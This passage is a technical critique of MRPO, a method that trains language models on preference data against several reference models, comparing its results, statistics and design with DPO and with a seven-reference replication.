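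The choice of 0.1 weakens the evidence because it may have been based on test results. The table reports test accuracies, and Le and colleagues list only training and test splits for S3, with no mention of separate data for choosing $\epsilon_{\max}$. They also use 0.1 in their main comparison on the small datasets, where S3 shows the largest gain over DPO. If they picked the value after seeing the results in the table, the gain on S3 is probably too high. The gains on S1 and S2, the other two small datasets, would not be affected if the choice was based on S3 alone. The accuracy for each setting is also measured against its own virtual reference, so the rows are not directly comparable.

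Another experiment compared the adaptive band at $\epsilon_{\max} = 0.1$ with a fixed band of 0.1 on S1, S2 and S3. The adaptive band did better on all three, which Le and colleagues take as evidence that adapting the width matters. But the two adaptive widths sum to 0.1, so they average 0.05, half the width of the fixed band. A fixed band of 0.05 would have separated the benefit of adapting the width from the benefit of a tighter limit.

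Le and colleagues report that Multi-DPO also needed clipping, because training did not converge without it. Wu and Echarghaoui instead divided each log-probability by the response's length, which also brings the references closer together. The MRPO loss they write out has no clipping step. With the original confidence weights, training broke down within five batches on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset with fairly long responses, and lower learning rates did not help.

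They attribute the failure to the harmonic mean, which tracks the lowest reference value for each response. They say this makes the difference between the two responses highly sensitive to tiny changes. This explanation is doubtful because the references are frozen during training, and even if each reference's per-token log-probability changed by up to some amount, the difference would change by at most twice that amount. It remains unclear what caused the failure and whether MRPO's own clipping would have prevented it.

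### Do the confidence weights help?

On the three small datasets, Le and colleagues compared the adaptive weights with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The adaptive weights matched, beat or came close to the best fixed weight. The differences were minor, and the main advantage of the adaptive weights was that they didn't have to be tuned.

One would expect small differences with the harmonic mean. In the worked pair, raising the second reference's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the virtual log-ratio only from −38.5 to −34.3, and the gradient factor from 0.54 to 0.64. The experiment provides little evidence that the confidence formula identifies the better reference for each pair.

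The formula sets the weights from the same labelled pair used to compute the loss. Wu and Echarghaoui object that this is statistically unsound because it leaks label information, biases the training loss downwards and creates a mismatch between training and testing.

The weighting formula does not leak the preference labels. It takes the absolute difference between two log-probabilities, so swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected" leaves every weight unchanged. In the worked pair, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 whichever response the rater chose. The clipping widths don't depend on the labels either, since each response keeps its own width after a swap. A developer can therefore compute the whole virtual reference for an unlabelled pair, and do so the same way at test time.

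Setting the weights separately for each pair conflicts with the derivation of the loss, which treats the virtual reference as a fixed function of the prompt and the response. Under ARWC and the adaptive band, a response's virtual probability also depends on the response it is paired with. If answer A appears in one pair with B and in another with C, it can have two different virtual probabilities, in which case the closed-form optimum no longer describes the policy that minimizes the combined loss. This conflict doesn't arise when the training data has only one pair per prompt.

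Wu and Echarghaoui argue more convincingly that a reference model can be confident but wrong. In the worked pair, the reference that is wrong by 40 units gets four times the weight of the one that is wrong by 10. A large gap may also be due only to a difference in length between the responses.

In their own runs, they tested two weighting schemes that use the same idea of confidence but average it over many pairs, from either a validation set or the previous training batch, after adjusting for length. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, the largest of their seven references, was the most overconfident and wrong, yet it received most of the weight under both schemes. The validation-set weights had almost no relation to how accurately the seven references ranked test pairs, with rank correlations of −0.11 on one dataset and −0.02 on the other. These results are for averaged weights rather than MRPO's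 per-pair formula, but both methods give a model more weight for large gaps, whether or not it ranks the responses correctly.

### Computing cost

MRPO trains one model and needs only that model to generate answers, so generation takes the same compute as after DPO. The extra work comes before training, when each additional reference scores both responses in every pair. For the roughly 61,000 training pairs in UltraFeedback, two additional references require about 244,000 scorings. Each scoring produces a single number, so storage is negligible.

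Clipping and weighting use only these stored numbers, so a developer can reduce each pair to one virtual log-ratio in advance and train with an ordinary DPO loss that reads that value from a file. The saving depends on a fixed dataset, because if the policy generates new responses during training, every reference model has to score them as they appear.

A reference model with a different tokenizer does not necessarily hurt training. Liu and colleagues found that Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, improved further under DPO with Llama 3 as its reference, even though the two models use different tokenizers.

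The published formulas work for any number of references, but according to Wu and Echarghaoui, the released code supports only two and relies on shortcuts specific to that case. They infer that MRPO is untested with more than two references, though Le and colleagues report benchmark results with three.

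## Whether several references do better than one

MRPO has higher preference accuracy than DPO in all twelve of Le and colleagues' main comparisons. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat with a Mistral 7B model as the second reference, then swapped the two models' roles. DPO always used a copy of the policy as its only reference. Of the six datasets, S1 contains general questions, S2 questions about AI and S3 mathematics problems, and the other three are large public datasets. The accuracies are percentages, averaged over five runs for S1 to S3 and three runs for the rest.

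| Dataset | Training pairs | Test pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, MRPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 364 | 3,276 | 93.9 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| S2 | 502 | 502 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| S3 | 2,178 | 242 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| HelpSteer | 8,100 | 418 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 2,000 | 69.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Nectar | 164,000 | 19,000 | 75.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

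Le and colleagues say the advantage is greatest when preference data is limited. The table gives little support for this. With Llama as the policy, the average gain is 4.1 points on the three small datasets and 3.8 on the three large ones. With Mistral, the gains are 1.6 and 0.7 points. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so a proper test would be to train on different-sized subsets of one dataset.

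Llama gains more than Mistral on every dataset. Le and colleagues attribute this to Mistral being the stronger model on these tasks and therefore the more useful second reference. That explanation fits most of the table but not S3, where Llama gains the most even though Mistral scores lower than Llama under DPO.

### How large the gains are relative to the noise

Le and colleagues mark a result as statistically different when Cohen's effect size is at least 0.5, meaning the gap between two averages is at least half the standard deviation between runs. This threshold ignores the number of runs, so it is not a significance test. With five runs per method, an effect size of 0.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.45 in an ordinary t-test, so chance alone would produce a gap that large almost half the time.

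A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value below 0.05 for only two of the twelve gains, those for Llama on S1 and HelpSteer. The largest gain, 6.5 points for Llama on S3, has a p-value of about 0.09. It amounts to 16 of the 242 test pairs, and both methods score close to the 50% expected from guessing. Twelve gains in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, unless the measurement favours MRPO.

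The AAAI version adds comparisons with other ways of using two references, all of which scored below MRPO. One optimises the multi-reference objective directly with reinforcement learning and reached only 67.6% on S1 with Llama. Another adds a distillation penalty to DPO to pull the policy towards the second model, and reached 78.4%. Multi-DPO reached 95.6% on S1 but only 41.1% on S3.

Another baseline, "Mean Ref", could be the most informative of all, but the paper does not define it. If it averages the references' log-probabilities, it is the geometric mean, and the experiment compares MRPO with the exact solution to MRPO's own objective. If it averages the probabilities, it is a different method. Its results on S3, 45.6 ± 4.4 for Llama and 51.3 ± 1.2 for Mistral, are also identical to those Le and colleagues gave for Multi-DPO in their preprint. The AAAI version has new, lower Multi-DPO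 figures on S3 but keeps the old ones on S1 and S2. The two rows may have been mixed up, so we can't use the Mean Ref results to tell whether the harmonic mean beats the geometric one.

### Different yardsticks for the two methods

The preference accuracies above are implicit-reward accuracies. Le and colleagues compute the rewards relative to the single reference for DPO and the virtual reference for MRPO, so the same policy can get different scores.

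Suppose the initialising reference gives a long preferred response a log-probability of −300 and a short rejected one −100, while the second reference gives them −500 and −200. The log-ratio is then −200 under the initialising reference and, after clipping and weighting with the published settings, about −219 under the virtual reference. Before training, the policy is a copy of the initialising reference, so its log-ratio is also −200. It therefore already ranks the pair correctly by about 19 units relative to the virtual reference, while its margin relative to the initialising reference is zero.

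This happens when the second model gives lower probabilities overall and the preferred response is the less probable one. In other cases the virtual reference makes the test harder for MRPO. The direction of the overall bias in these experiments is unknown.

The same problem affects the reward margins that Le and colleagues report for the large datasets. The reward margin is the average difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, and MRPO's margins are 10–20% higher than DPO's. On UltraFeedback, the margin with Llama is 0.82 for MRPO and 0.70 for DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap of 0.12 corresponds to 1.2 units of log-ratio. Two identical policies would show the same gap if the log-ratio between the two responses were on average 1.2 units lower under the virtual reference than under DPO's reference. The largest gap, for Mistral on Nectar, would take a shift of 4.8 units,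 which is still small for responses with log-probabilities in the hundreds.

Scoring both policies against the same reference would remove the problem. So would checking which response is more likely under each policy's own probabilities. Neither requires new training.

### Judged answers and benchmarks

Tests of the models' own answers do not depend on a reference. Le and colleagues had models trained on Nectar answer the first 300 test prompts from each of two datasets, then asked GPT-4o which answer was more helpful. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, MRPO won 45.0% of the comparisons and lost 31.3%. On Alpaca-Eval, a set of general instructions, it won 24.0% and lost 15.3%, and the remaining 60.7% were ties.

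Excluding ties, MRPO won 135 of 229 comparisons on HH-RLHF and 72 of 118 on Alpaca-Eval. A sign test gives p-values of about 0.01 and 0.02, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain these results. They are the paper's best evidence for MRPO. However, the test treats the trained models as fixed, and another training run could give a different result. The win rates also aren't corrected for answer length, which often influences model judges, although a 200-token cap limits how much longer one answer can be than the other.

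For the benchmarks, Le and colleagues trained all the parameters of each policy on UltraFeedback, whereas their preference experiments updated only small added matrices. They averaged the scores on six tests from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. The preprint also has results with two references and with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

| Policy | Before training | DPO | MRPO, two references | MRPO, three references |
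|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 54.5 | 54.0 | – | 55.3 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 39.4 | – |

With three references, MRPO is about one point ahead of DPO on average, but most of that lead comes from one test per model. Mistral scores 60.5 with MRPO and 53.7 with DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On the other five tests, the two methods have nearly the same average, 67.2 and 67.3. Llama's gain comes mainly from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. MRPO is 5.8 points ahead on that test and 0.2 ahead on average on the others. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, DPO scores higher than MRPO with all three 7B policies.

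Judging by the Qwen results, part of the benefit may come from training that changes the model less. DPO lowered Qwen's score on three of the six tests. MRPO kept four scores within 0.2 points of their starting values and raised GSM8K from 21.1 to 23.7. A larger $\beta$ or a lower learning rate might also have protected Qwen's scores under DPO, but Le and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They also give no standard deviations for the benchmarks, so it is hard to tell whether a gain as small as TinyLlama's 0.2 points is more than noise.

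None of these experiments includes DPO with a different single reference, such as a Llama policy with Mistral as its only reference. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether MRPO's gains come from using several references or just from using a different reference.

### A test with seven references

Wu and Echarghaoui included this baseline. Their policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. The seven references were a copy of the policy and six larger models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama, Yi and Phi families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained the policy for one pass over 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers, and tested it on 1,000 pairs. They ran each experiment with three random seeds on UltraFeedback and five on SafeRLHF.

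Besides the two weighting schemes based on average confidence, they tried two others. One weights each reference in proportion to its accuracy on a validation set. The other treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees how well it works. For each batch, it picks one reference by Thompson sampling, which favours options that have worked well but still tries uncertain ones. A choice counts as a success if the policy's accuracy on a sample of validation pairs goes up.

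The paper's accuracy measure is the share of test pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher log-probability per token than the rejected one. This calculation doesn't use a reference model, so it is the same for every method.

On SafeRLHF, DPO with any one of the seven references except the overconfident Phi-3 Medium beat every multi-reference method. On UltraFeedback, the same six references beat every multi-reference method except Multi-DPO with accuracy weights, whose lead was small relative to the error bars. The original MRPO weights had the lowest accuracy on SafeRLHF and failed numerically on UltraFeedback. One of the six references is the copy of the policy, so ordinary DPO with no extra models already did better than nearly all the multi-reference methods.

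Multi-DPO also matched or outperformed MRPO under almost every weighting scheme, the opposite of what Le and colleagues found. This agrees with the mathematics, in which Multi-DPO is closer than MRPO to the exact solution. But Le and colleagues scored Multi-DPO against a single reference even though it trains against two, which may also explain part of the disagreement.

The accuracy weights did best of the four schemes, but it is unclear why. They were higher for references that ranked test pairs well, yet those references were hardly better than the others when used alone in DPO. On SafeRLHF, the rank correlation between the weights and the single-reference results was only 0.02. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the weights may have helped by being nearly equal, which could make the updates less noisy. The bandit came second, though it had little useful feedback to learn from. Validation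 accuracy did not change after an update in roughly 30–40% of batches or more.

### Why one reference might be enough

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that nearly all the useful signal comes from the preference pairs, and that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent. They compare the reference's role to that of zero in ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Zero is chosen to keep the solution stable, not because it is a good estimate, and adding more targets would not obviously help. They also suggest that several references can pull the policy in conflicting directions. In one SafeRLHF run, test accuracy fell at one or two of ten checkpoints under single-reference DPO, and at four or five under the other methods.

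Their data partly support this view. On UltraFeedback, the correlation between a reference's accuracy and the accuracy of the policy trained with it was 0.06 (standard error 0.31). On SafeRLHF it was 0.25 (standard error 0.10), so a better reference may have helped a little. The poor result with Phi-3 also shows that the choice of reference can matter.

The idea that the reference checks coherence fits RLHF better than DPO. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever text the policy generates, so it penalizes incoherent text to which the reference assigns low probability. The DPO loss uses the reference only on the training pairs, so it has no such check.

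Their length-normalised losses shrink the references' log-ratios, which may also explain why the choice of reference mattered so little. If two references differ by one unit per token on a pair, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the sigmoid's argument changes by only 0.1, and a gradient factor of 0.50 becomes 0.525. Under ordinary DPO, the same disagreement on two 200-token responses would change the argument by 20. Unless $\beta$ is much larger in the normalised loss, the reference has little influence on training, whatever its quality.

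The experiment has other limits, most of which Wu and Echarghaoui acknowledge. They used one very small policy, few seeds and a single pass over the data, and did little tuning of $\beta$ or the learning rate. Most of the references were about equally accurate, so a good combination had little chance to stand out. They also do not mention MRPO's clipping. In Le and colleagues' own test, MRPO without clipping also did worse than DPO. Whether clipped MRPO would beat DPO with the best single reference is still unknown.

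Experiments with the exact solution do not fill this gap. According to Wu and Echarghaoui, the 2025 paper that derived the solution tests only pairs of references, and its implementation recomputes their outputs throughout training. Wu and Echarghaoui considered this too computationally demanding for seven models, so they stored the reference values in advance.

### Other ways to treat the reference

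Many variants of DPO change the role of the reference without adding more references. SimPO drops the reference. It scores each response by the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by the same margin in every pair. If Wu and Echarghaoui are right that the reference contributes little, this is a natural simplification, and it also avoids scoring the data with another model.

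Other methods update the reference during training by replacing it with the current policy or blending the two. The reference then follows the policy, so the policy can move further from its starting point than with a frozen reference.

Before training starts, SALSA, the method described in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, averages the weights of two independently fine-tuned models to make one reference. The result is an ordinary language model, so training doesn't have to reconcile two sets of log-probabilities. But the two models must have the same architecture, which rules out combinations such as Llama and Mistral. In tests with Llama, Mistral and Gemma policies, SALSA consistently did better than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

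Other methods are designed to limit the harm from a poor reference. One doubly robust method, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, remains statistically consistent if either the reference or the model of human preferences is correct. MRPO has no such guarantee, since a reference with very low probabilities can dominate the harmonic mean even if the others are good.

Model fusion is closest to MRPO in its aim, which is to transfer the strengths of several source models to one. Some fusion methods use answers written by the source models as training examples. This gives the policy new text to learn from, whereas MRPO's extra references only score answers already in the dataset.

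Le and colleagues compared MRPO with DPO, Multi-DPO, Mean Ref, reinforcement learning and distillation. Wu and Echarghaoui compared it with DPO and Multi-DPO. Neither paper tests it against SimPO, an updated reference, SALSA or a doubly robust loss, so it is unclear how MRPO compares with them.

Follow-up work on MRPO appears to be limited. Wu and Echarghaoui wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no other proposals for setting its weights. They also found that the DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, did not support multiple references, so they wrote their own code. Le and colleagues have released an implementation built on LLaMA-Factory, another open-source library.
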